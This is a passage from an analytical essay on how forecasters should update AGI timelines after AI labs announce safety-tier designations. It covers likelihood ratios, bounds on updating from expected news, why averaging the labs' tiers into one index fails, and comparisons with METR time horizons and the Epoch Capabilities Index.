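If a company making confirmed designations is wrong about only 5% of the models that have not crossed, the two probabilities become 0.794 and 0.608, the ratio is 1.31, and the forecast rises to 36%. A company that waits for proof will also miss some real crossings, but if it caught 70% of them instead of 98%, the ratio would still be about 1.30.

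So the difference between "we cannot rule it out" and "we have established it" changes the forecast by only about three percentage points here. Even if the company never made a mistake, the forecast would still round to 36%, because the ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33.

### Why the link to AGI matters so much

The 0.8 and the 0.6 describe how strongly the threshold is linked to AGI. Changing them has a large effect:

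| Chance the model has crossed, if AGI is coming by the date | Chance the model has crossed, if it is not | Forecast after a precautionary designation | Forecast after a confirmed designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 33% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 37% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 41% | 54% |

With chances of 0.8 and 0.4, a finding from a cautious company that often raises false alarms moves the forecast to 37%. With chances of 0.8 and 0.6, even a finding from a company that is never wrong moves it less. In biology, then, a forecaster gains more from thinking about how the threshold relates to AGI than from working out how sure the company was.

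The two chances are probably close together for biology, because helping a novice is much easier than doing most cognitive work as well as a professional. AI could cross the biology threshold and reach AGI three years later, or thirty. Biology scores tend to rise with general ability, but even a skill that followed general ability perfectly could appear long before AGI, whether AGI comes early or late.

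People with different AGI forecasts also make fairly similar short-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. That half tended to predict faster benchmark gains in 2025, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that people who expect AGI late may still expect fast progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward AGI. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. If two such people both expect models to become dangerous in biology soon, a high-risk designation gives little reason to favor one's AGI forecast over the other's.

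The general formula shows when a company's caution matters more. Let *a* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold if AGI is coming by the date, and *b* the chance if it is not. Let *s* be the chance that a real crossing leads to a designation, and *q* the chance of a false alarm. Then:

likelihood ratio = [*q* + (*s* − *q*)*a*] ÷ [*q* + (*s* − *q*)*b*]

As long as *a* is larger than *b* and *s* is larger than *q*, this ratio can't exceed either *a* ÷ *b* or *s* ÷ *q*. In the biology example, *a* ÷ *b* is 1.33 and *s* ÷ *q* is 2.45, so the weak link to AGI limits the ratio more than false alarms do. False alarms would be the tighter limit for a threshold that models would rarely cross unless AGI were close. A finding from a company that raises false alarms 40% of the time could then multiply the odds by at most 2.45, which would raise a 30% forecast to 51%.

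### How often companies raise a false alarm

The false alarm rate is unknown because measuring it requires knowing which models truly crossed the threshold, and the evidence on mid-2025 models conflicts. Novices gained no clear benefit from models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but a large one in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues. In the latter, novices with models were still right only about 17% of the time, compared with 5% for those without. Whether this counts as "significantly" helping someone make a weapon depends partly on how "significantly" is defined.

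In the first seven months of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI put Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in a higher biology tier and left Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini in a lower one. That is two false alarms in six if none of the models had really crossed the threshold, and none in four if Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both had. Six related models from two companies can't support a precise estimate, but a 40% false-alarm rate is on the cautious side.

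The rate could have been much higher for Opus 4, because Anthropic had planned the stronger protections in advance. If Anthropic would have kept to that plan whatever the tests found, the designation was certain and its likelihood ratio is 1. All the useful evidence is then in the test results published with it.

A precautionary designation is easy to mistake for a confirmed one. Epoch AI concluded that the survey's forecasters had been wrong to doubt that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". But OpenAI had been treating its main models as High in biology as a precaution, so the designation doesn't prove that the model has this ability. A forecaster who treats it as proof is using the 5% false alarm rate when the right figure may be nearer 40%.

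### A limit on updating from expected news

If a forecaster already expects an announcement, there is a simple limit on how far it can raise the forecast. The chance that AGI comes *and* the announcement happens can't be greater than the chance that AGI comes. Dividing both by the chance of the announcement gives:

new probability ≤ old probability ÷ probability already given to the announcement

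Someone who gave AGI a 30% chance and the announcement a 90% chance can therefore raise their AGI forecast to at most 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 33%. They should go that high only if they thought AGI could not arrive without the announcement. If they had given the announcement a 95% chance, the limit would be 32%, and at 50% it would be 60%. At 30% or less, the formula sets no limit.

The limit follows from a more general rule, which *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) proves from the basic laws of probability. A person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold after the news arrives, weighted by how likely each is. If it doesn't, they should change their forecast now.

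Their example compares two theories about a series of trials: that each trial succeeds half the time, and that the success rate is unknown and could be anything. After five successes in a row, someone who started out undecided should give the second theory a probability of 0.84 and a sixth success a probability of 0.80. If the sixth trial succeeds, their confidence in the second theory rises by only 0.06. If it fails, their confidence falls by 0.24, four times as much, because a failure was only a quarter as likely as a success.

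### Warnings from the companies

Anthropic gave such a warning before it designated Opus 4. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* concluded that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the ASL-3 thresholds not to need ASL-3 safeguards, but reported a "substantial probability" that the next model might need them. It gave no figure. A reader who took "substantial" to mean 70% could have raised a 30% forecast to at most 43% when the designation came. An employee who knew that Anthropic planned to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model regardless would have had no reason to change their forecast.

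In the same document, Anthropic wrote that most leading models might "soon face similar challenges in capability assessment". This was a warning about the difficulty of testing as well as about growing ability, so forecasters had reason to expect more "cannot rule out" findings even if models improved slowly.

OpenAI warned the public more than once but gave no exact date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) quotes an earlier system card in which OpenAI expected models to cross the biology threshold "in the near future". On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, while current ones, such as o3, remained below. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors"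 of o3 to reach that level.

When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High 29 days later, only the speed should have surprised an attentive reader. The exact week in which OpenAI launches a product is very weak evidence about whether AGI will come in the 2030s or the 2050s, so the likelihood ratio for the timing is close to 1. This is true even for someone who had given a designation a 90% chance within a year but only a 20% chance within a month. The lower probability raises the limit on how far the event can move a forecast, but the actual move can be much smaller.

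Six months before the June notice, the designation would have been significant new information. The survey that Epoch AI analysed ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and its median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to High by the end of 2025. Anyone who still held that view when the designation came in July had ignored several months of evidence.

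Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the warning arrives. In the worked example, the forecaster starts by giving the designation a 78% chance (0.3 × 0.864 + 0.7 × 0.748). Suppose a warning raises this to 90% and provides no other information relevant to AGI. The AGI forecast should then rise from 30% to just under 32%. If the designation follows, it should add little more than one point.

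### Silence and negative findings

If an announcement is likely, its absence should move a forecast more than its arrival. In the worked example, the probability of no designation is 0.136 if AGI is coming by the date and 0.252 if it is not, a ratio of 0.54. A forecaster who expected a designation by now but has not seen one should go from 30% to 19%. A designation would have added only three points, but it was much more likely, so the two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

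Months without the announcement of a new safety tier are also evidence, but people rarely notice them because they go unreported. Someone who raises their forecast at each new tier but never lowers it in between will drift towards expecting AGI soon, regardless of what the models can do.

The calculation assumes that the company would still make the announcement if its model crossed the threshold, but companies change their rules. The survey's median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI's rating for persuasion would rise to High in 2025. OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the lack of a High rating is no evidence about how persuasive its models became. The absence of ASL-4 is weak evidence for the same reason. In the example, if there were a 50% chance that the company had quietly stopped making designations for unrelated reasons, the lack of an announcement would lower the forecast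 only from 30% to 28%.

Explicit negative findings need the same care. Anthropic's decision to leave Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 should not have lowered anyone's forecast, because Anthropic placed the more capable Opus 4 at ASL-3 the same day, and AGI depends on the best models. The finding that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 concerned Anthropic's best model, but almost everyone expected it. A forecaster who had given that finding a 97% chance could not reasonably have lowered their AGI forecast from 30% to below about 28%, even if they thought the opposite finding would have made AGI certain.

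### Counting the same evidence twice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported possible dangers in biology within about ten weeks in the summer of 2025. Google DeepMind reported only an alert, but suppose all three had made precautionary designations like the one in the example. A forecaster might multiply the odds by 1.16 three times and get a probability of 40%.

This estimate is too high, because all three announcements concern the same question: whether the best models of the time could help a novice make a weapon. Once the forecaster is nearly sure that they could, further designations add almost nothing. If the companies' mistakes were unrelated, the correct answer would be just under 36%. If all three used similar tests and consulted the same specialists, their mistakes would tend to coincide, and the answer would be closer to the 33% that one designation justifies. No number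 of biology designations could raise the forecast above 36%, which is what a designation from an infallible company would justify.

A forecaster can also count evidence twice when there is only one announcement. Companies base designations partly on test scores, and many forecasters have already seen similar scores or extended the trend in them. If their 30% includes that evidence, the probabilities in the calculation have to describe how likely the designation was *given those scores*, and these will usually be closer together than 0.8 and 0.6.

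Astra is the clearest case of two announcements about one fact. OpenAI had far stronger evidence for its September finding, but it was answering the question it had left open in August. With the example's invented numbers, the August statement raises the forecast from 30% to 33%, and the September finding raises it to 36%. Someone who treated the September finding as separate news would have applied its full ratio of 1.31 to the 33% forecast and reached 39%.

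In August, the forecaster should also have allowed for the possibility that OpenAI would withdraw its concern. On these numbers, there was an 82% chance that OpenAI would confirm the concern, which would have added about three points to the forecast, and an 18% chance that it would find Astra below the threshold. That finding would have lowered the forecast to 19%, below its level before the August increase, because the forecaster would have learned that the best model lacked an ability it would probably have had if AGI were coming by the date.

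### Does it matter that the numbers are invented?

The exact figures deserve little trust, because nobody can measure any of these probabilities. A forecaster who replaced 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.9 and 0.3 would get quite a different answer, and no experiment could prove that forecaster wrong.

Some of the conclusions don't depend on the particular inputs, though. A confirmed designation raises a forecast more than a precautionary one if it better distinguishes models that crossed the threshold from models that didn't, and if crossing the threshold is positively linked to AGI. The limit on how far an expected announcement can raise a forecast depends only on the forecaster's own probabilities of AGI and of the announcement. Whatever they believe about biology, forecasters who say they knew the announcement was coming and then double their forecast from 30% to 60% have contradicted themselves.

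With a likelihood ratio, people who disagree about AGI can also agree on how strongly an announcement counts as evidence. A ratio of 1.16 takes a sceptic from 10% to 11% and someone who expects AGI soon from 60% to 63%. They can then argue about why their initial estimates were so different, which matters much more than the designation.

Small changes also seem to be normal among careful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, about nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the 264 experts and skilled forecasters who answered both times, 74% moved by no more than one level. Several tier announcements and a great deal of other AI news came out between the two surveys. The question was about AI's impact, not the date of AGI, so the comparison is loose.

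The direction of the update is not certain, because a designation can slow a company down, as happened to some of the work on Astra. The calculation assumes that a crossing is more likely if AGI is coming by the forecast date. If a designation led governments or companies to pause AI development for years, however, the announcement could be a reason to expect AGI later.

### When a large update would be right

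A designation deserves a large update if it was unexpected, the evidence for it is strong, and models would seldom cross the threshold unless AGI were near. Whether it was unexpected depends on the forecaster. Suppose that in 2025 someone saw a 30% chance that a model would reach Critical hacking ability by late 2026 if AGI was coming by their chosen date, and a 5% chance if it was not. With a 5% false alarm rate, the September finding on Astra should have raised their probability of AGI by that date from 30% to 59%. Estimates so far apart would be hard to defend, because hacking may improve well ahead of general ability. But someone who sincerely held them could not dismiss the finding on the grounds that it only concerns cybersecurity.

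Such numbers are easier to justify for AI research thresholds. Suppose a company's models have a 50% chance of being able to replace its research staff if AGI is coming by the forecast date, and a 5% chance if it is not. A confirmed finding, with a 5% false alarm rate, would raise a 30% forecast to 70%. A precautionary finding, with a 40% false alarm rate, would raise it only to 41%. The company's degree of certainty therefore makes a difference of 29 points, compared with three in the biology example. False alarms can easily outnumber real crossings when real crossings are rare.

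This is a reason to read the wording of AI research announcements much more closely than that of biology announcements, and to keep track of warnings such as Anthropic's statement to investors that it might soon meet its threshold. If a forecaster takes that statement seriously enough to give a confirmed finding a 60% chance, while leaving AGI at 30%, the finding can raise the AGI forecast to at most 50%.

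## Can the companies' tiers be combined into one index of progress?

A single announcement usually justifies only a small change in a forecast, so forecasters might want to combine many of them into an index. They could assign a number to each company's current tier, average the numbers every month, and present the average as a measure of AI progress.

### The case for an index

People who don't know the difference between an ASL and a CCL could follow a single public number. They would also be less likely to overreact to one company's announcement, because the average would move by only a fraction of the change in that company's tier.

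Averaging the tiers might also reduce the effect of each company's quirks. For example, Anthropic planned its first ASL-3 protections before it had tested the model, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers on some biology tests. Suppose each company's tier reflects the true state of AI plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors of three companies are unrelated, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.58 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6 because the companies test in similar ways, the standard deviation is √((1 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 3), or about 0.86 points, which is still a little better than relying on one company.

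The Epoch Capabilities Index can combine very different benchmarks because many models have taken several of them. Safety tiers lack this overlap because OpenAI and Anthropic each announce ratings for their own models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that OpenAI rates High would also have needed ASL-3.

The error calculation also assumes that all three companies estimate the same thing on the same scale. If they don't, averaging their tiers won't give a better estimate.

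### What each company measures

The table below uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Domain and level | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
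| Biology: Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop and use weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Biology: OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with basic relevant training | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Biology: OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat without human help | Not stated |
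| Biology: Google DeepMind, Uplift Level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Cybersecurity: Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Cybersecurity: OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important flaws | Existing limits on the scale of attacks |
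| Cybersecurity: OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, since the model works without human help | Break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out new kinds of attack | Not stated |
| Cybersecurity: Google DeepMind, Uplift Level 1 | Not stated | Carry out "high impact cyber attacks" that add severe harm | A world without generative AI |

A combined index is most likely to work in biology. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold both concern amateurs with some training, and Google DeepMind's level is similar. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines are also nearly the same, since few people used generative AI in 2021.

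The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift, however. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 15% could do it with the AI models already on sale, and 18% could do it with a new model. The new model makes success 3.6 times as likely as in 2021 but only 1.2 times as likely as with the models already on sale, so a company would report large uplift against the older baseline and very little against the newer one. Anthropic doesn't specify a baseline for known weapons, so outsiders can't tell which figure would count.

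The companies also consider different amounts of harm. OpenAI counts thousands of casualties as severe harm, while Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe dangers, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

Cybersecurity tiers are much harder to combine, because Anthropic's current policy has no cybersecurity threshold to compare with OpenAI's Critical threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical or biological weapons, new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's web page about the policy, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed this version as the latest.

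Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold either, although the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry group of AI developers, includes an entry for Anthropic in its table of cyber thresholds. The entry, which takes its wording from that policy, describes the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic does have tiers that cover cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote to comply with a Californian law.

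Anthropic had no cybersecurity tier, so someone building an index could either leave the company out of the cybersecurity average or count it as zero. Neither choice works well, because an index based on the main policies would have shown no change when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026 over its hacking ability.

### Different standards of proof

The companies also need different amounts of evidence, and they don't all attach their labels to the same kind of thing.

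| Company | Standard of proof | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until February 2026, the company had to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. It now gives its judgement, with reasons, in regular risk reports. | "ASL-3" describes a set of safeguards |
| OpenAI | "Holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It has also treated models as High or Critical because it could not rule the level out. | A model's ability in one domain |
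| Google DeepMind | An early-warning test sets off an alert, and the company then assesses how close the model is to the CCL. | A model's ability in one domain |

An index that combined Anthropic's ASL-3 with OpenAI's High would average a set of protections with a capability, and the two can change separately. OpenAI may weaken the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. A measure based on safeguards could therefore fall after a competitor released a poorly protected model, even if every model had become more capable.

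A company's finding that it has met a threshold may not be about an existing model. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). An index of models would therefore have recorded a different result that week from an index of companies.

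### Why averaging the labels fails

Suppose an index-maker somehow solved all these problems and sorted every level into three ranks: lowest, middle and top. In month A, two companies each have a model at the middle rank. In month B, one company's model is at the lowest rank and the other's is at the top. Whether AI looks more advanced in month A or month B depends on the numbers the index-maker gives the ranks:

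| Values for lowest, middle and top | Average in month A | Average in month B | Month that looks more advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 | A |

All three codings rank the tiers correctly. Month B scores higher if the middle value is less than halfway from the lowest to the highest, and month A scores higher if it is more than halfway. To decide which month is ahead, the index-maker would have to know whether the step from middle to top is larger than the step from lowest to middle.

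The companies have not specified how far apart their tiers are. OpenAI's definitions, for example, only rank Critical above High. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal, and an average of ordinal labels depends partly on the spacing someone chose for them.

The same problem affects a single company's ratings. In September 2026, Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. If "below High" counts as 0 and High as 1, an imaginary model that is High in all three averages 1. Astra averages 0.83, 1 or 1.33, depending on whether Critical counts as 1.5, 2 or 3. The average could therefore rank the imaginary model above Astra, level with it or below it. A forecaster interested in AGI would probably find the imaginary model more significant, because it would have reached High in AI self-improvement.

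If no company's rating in any domain fell from one month to the next and at least one rose, the later month ranks higher under any numbering that gives higher tiers higher numbers. The rise in OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings from below High to High and then to Critical is clear without an index.

A median would avoid the spacing problem because it depends only on order. But the index-maker would first have to decide whether Google DeepMind's Uplift Level 1 ranks above or below OpenAI's High. A median of three companies would also ignore how far ahead the leader was. If OpenAI's model went from High to Critical, that would be the most striking change so far, yet the median might not change.

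### The thresholds change over time

An index would need a fairly stable list of thresholds to compare one year with another, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both removed important items from their lists.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of an AI to keep itself running, copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, the company reduced this threshold to a checkpoint, explaining that it had chosen the original partly to have something in place while it learned more about the danger. The checkpoint is no longer in its table of thresholds.

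Six months later, in April 2025, OpenAI also changed how it treated this ability, splitting its "model autonomy" category into three parts. Self-improvement kept its High and Critical levels. Autonomous replication and the ability to carry out long tasks alone became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without assigning those levels. An index that included autonomy in mid-2024 would have lost most of that component at both companies by spring 2025, for reasons unrelated to how autonomous the models were.

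In the same revision, OpenAI deleted its Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in how it ran the framework. This makes sense for a safety policy, since neither level required any action, but it creates a break in the data. With Low scored as 1 and Medium as 2, a model that was Medium in two of four categories and Low in the other two averages 1.5. Under the new rules, the same model is below High in all four. Its average falls to 1 if "below High" is scored as 1 and rises to 2 if it is scored as 2, even though the model hasn't changed.

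OpenAI also dropped persuasion in April 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to its research categories. Persuasion partly returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a May 2026 document about its legal duties, but the framework sets no levels for it. Google DeepMind has a CCL for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, and Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for it.

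Smaller changes to the companies' tiers also add up. In May 2025, Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the July 2026 version covers only chemical and biological ones. Google DeepMind had two cyber CCLs when it tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and has one now. One of the Tracked Capability Levels it added in April 2026 covers weapons attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

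Most of these revisions were probably improvements, and a company that never changed its thresholds would be ignoring what it had learned. Price statisticians have a similar problem when people stop buying one product and start buying another. They can connect the old and new product lists by pricing both in the same month. An AI index would need companies to rate the same model under both the old and new policies whenever they revised their thresholds.

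### Attempts at a common standard

Several organisations have tried to compare the companies' safety policies or make them more alike. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's review of their common elements. The similarities METR found are mostly in procedure, and two companies can follow the same procedure with quite different thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cybersecurity thresholds mostly concern two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human help. However, companies usually require uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining how much that is. The Forum warned that this makes it harder to set "consistent and reliably comparable safety benchmarks across organizations". It also found little agreement about what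 counts as a well-defended target.

Its table shows how misleading level names can be. Microsoft counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that can do far more, without human help. Meta numbers its cyber outcomes from 1 to 3. The second is finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, and the third is large-scale fraud and scams, which is not obviously a step beyond the second.

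Companies can also make opposite decisions at tiers with the same name. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares companies' risk thresholds, including those of Meta, whose policy at the time was to stop developing a model that reached the company's "critical" level. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days after rating it Critical.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has produced more agreement about which dangers to assess. A template by METR (2025) for companies following the code has four main categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses the same four in its Frontier Governance Framework. But each company still defines its own tiers within these categories.

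OpenAI's tiers for this purpose run from 1 to 3. In cybersecurity, the wording of Tiers 2 and 3 closely follows that of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. But the document counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far less than the framework requires. Someone building an index could easily mistake "Critical" and "Tier 3" for two separate findings about the same model.

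The companies have called for more shared measurement. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that leading developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks and publish the results. The proposal includes offensive cyber operations, for which Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for governments to develop "common ways to measure" progress towards AI that improves itself (Lehane, 2026). He also asked for shared rules on when development should slow or stop, and described the current arrangement as a "fragmented system of private governance".

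OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the aim as a "shared technical language". These plans for common tests and criteria would not yet let anyone convert ASL-3 into a point on OpenAI's scale.

### Counting events or using one test

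A simple alternative to an index is to keep a separate count for each domain. To stop companies with frequent releases from dominating, it should include only the first time a company announces each level, and not every later model with the same rating. It should also separate precautionary findings from confirmed ones. Applied to the announcements from Claude Opus 4 to Astra, the count looks like this:

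| Domain | Precautionary | Confirmed | Alert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, mainly biological | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 0 | 1 (Google DeepMind) |
| Cybersecurity | 2 (OpenAI, at High and then Critical) | 1 (OpenAI, at Critical) | 1 (Google DeepMind) |

Three companies raised similar concerns about biology without confirming them, while one company went much further in cybersecurity and confirmed its finding. An average would hide this difference, which is more informative than any single number. The count still excludes anything companies choose not to announce, and Anthropic's absence from the cybersecurity row doesn't indicate how well its models can hack.

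The better solution is to ignore the tiers and give every company's models the same test. British and American government institutes did this when they compared Kimi K3 with leading American models on one simulated network. The results were in the same units, so readers could see which models were ahead and by how much.

The companies are not close to combining their tiers into one index on their own. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in connection with cyber risk. SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary bug-fixing, is the only one that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all cited. The list is not comprehensive, but it suggests that the three companies share few, if any, public tests of hacking itself.

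To compare models fairly, testers have to give each one the same tools, time and number of attempts as well as the same questions. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would pass an OpenAI Cyber Range scenario about 81% of the time, because OpenAI requires only one success in 16 tries. A company that allowed one try would report 10% for the same model. The Forum notes that developers have no standard way of equipping models for these tests, which makes their results difficult to compare.

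A common test would also need new, unpublished tasks, since models may have seen old ones in training, and harder tasks as models improved. Testers could keep the scale consistent by running a few older models on each new version of the test. Even then, a hacking test would measure progress only in hacking. An index of general benchmarks would better suit people who want one number for general progress, because it at least includes the kinds of work that the safety tiers leave out.

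## What the announcements add to benchmark and task-length trends

Serious AGI forecasters already track general AI progress, mostly through indices that combine many benchmarks and estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. A tier announcement should change their forecasts only if it contains information these measures lack. The biology designations of 2025 and the first High rating in cybersecurity added little new information. OpenAI's August 2026 statement about Astra added more, because the model's scores were not yet public.

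### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate it. METR uses more than a hundred tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent tries each task six times.

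METR then fits a curve to the agent's results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, and *k* determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. METR gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 25 minutes. These two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should succeed at roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

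The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Astra's 29-hour attack on a web browser therefore does not imply a 29-hour time horizon, since a human expert might have needed far longer.

A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed far more often on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed group.

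Until about mid-2024, the longest time horizon doubled roughly every seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 had been 4.3 months, or almost a sevenfold increase each year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures as about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR added that result in May 2026, and it was still the latest entry in August.

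Sixteen hours is also where the measurements stop being reliable, because METR has too few long tasks. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was already uncertain, at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

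METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. The people METR timed were new to the code, so an employee who knew it well would probably have been faster. Agents do much worse when METR judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. If METR could measure time horizons for all economically valuable work, it would expect the longest to be hundreds or thousands of times the shortest.

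### Two general indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists the models that set records. An OpenAI model released on 10 June 2025 scored 147.5, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5. This 15-point gain in a year equals about three doublings of the time horizon at the old conversion rate. METR's doubling time of 4.3 months gives 2.8 doublings a year, so the two measures agree well.

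The company Artificial Analysis publishes another index, which it updates more often. According to its announcement, the September 2026 version weights agent tasks at 30%, coding at 20%, general knowledge and document work at 30%, and scientific reasoning at 20%. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had the second-ranked model after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

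The Artificial Analysis index has no category for hacking or dangerous biology. Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which includes many hacking benchmarks that its general index leaves out. Forecasters can compare this public trend with the cybersecurity tiers, but they have nothing equally good for biology.

### The designations beside the trends

METR and Epoch AI did not measure every model that received a designation, so the table includes other leading models from about the same time. METR used an older version of its method for the 2025 time horizons than for those from 2026.

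| Announcement | Time horizons | General index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4: 1 hour 20 minutes; OpenAI's o3: 1 hour 32 minutes | ECI record of 147.5 in June |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | o3: 1 hour 32 minutes; xAI's Grok 4: 1 hour 50 minutes | ECI record of 147.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (alert only), 1 August 2025 | Grok 4: 1 hour 50 minutes; GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes | ECI record of 147.5, then 150 six days later |
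| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2: 5.9 hours; Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours | GPT-5.3-Codex: 156.2 on the ECI, a record |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours | ECI record of 162.5 in June; Astra: 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch |

Claude Opus 4's time horizon was 12 minutes shorter than that of o3, which came out a month earlier. That difference is well within METR's margin of error. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, while OpenAI kept o3 below High in biology. The model with the longer measured time horizon was therefore not the first to reach a higher tier, and the comparison gives no sign that ASL-3 arrived with a jump in general ability.

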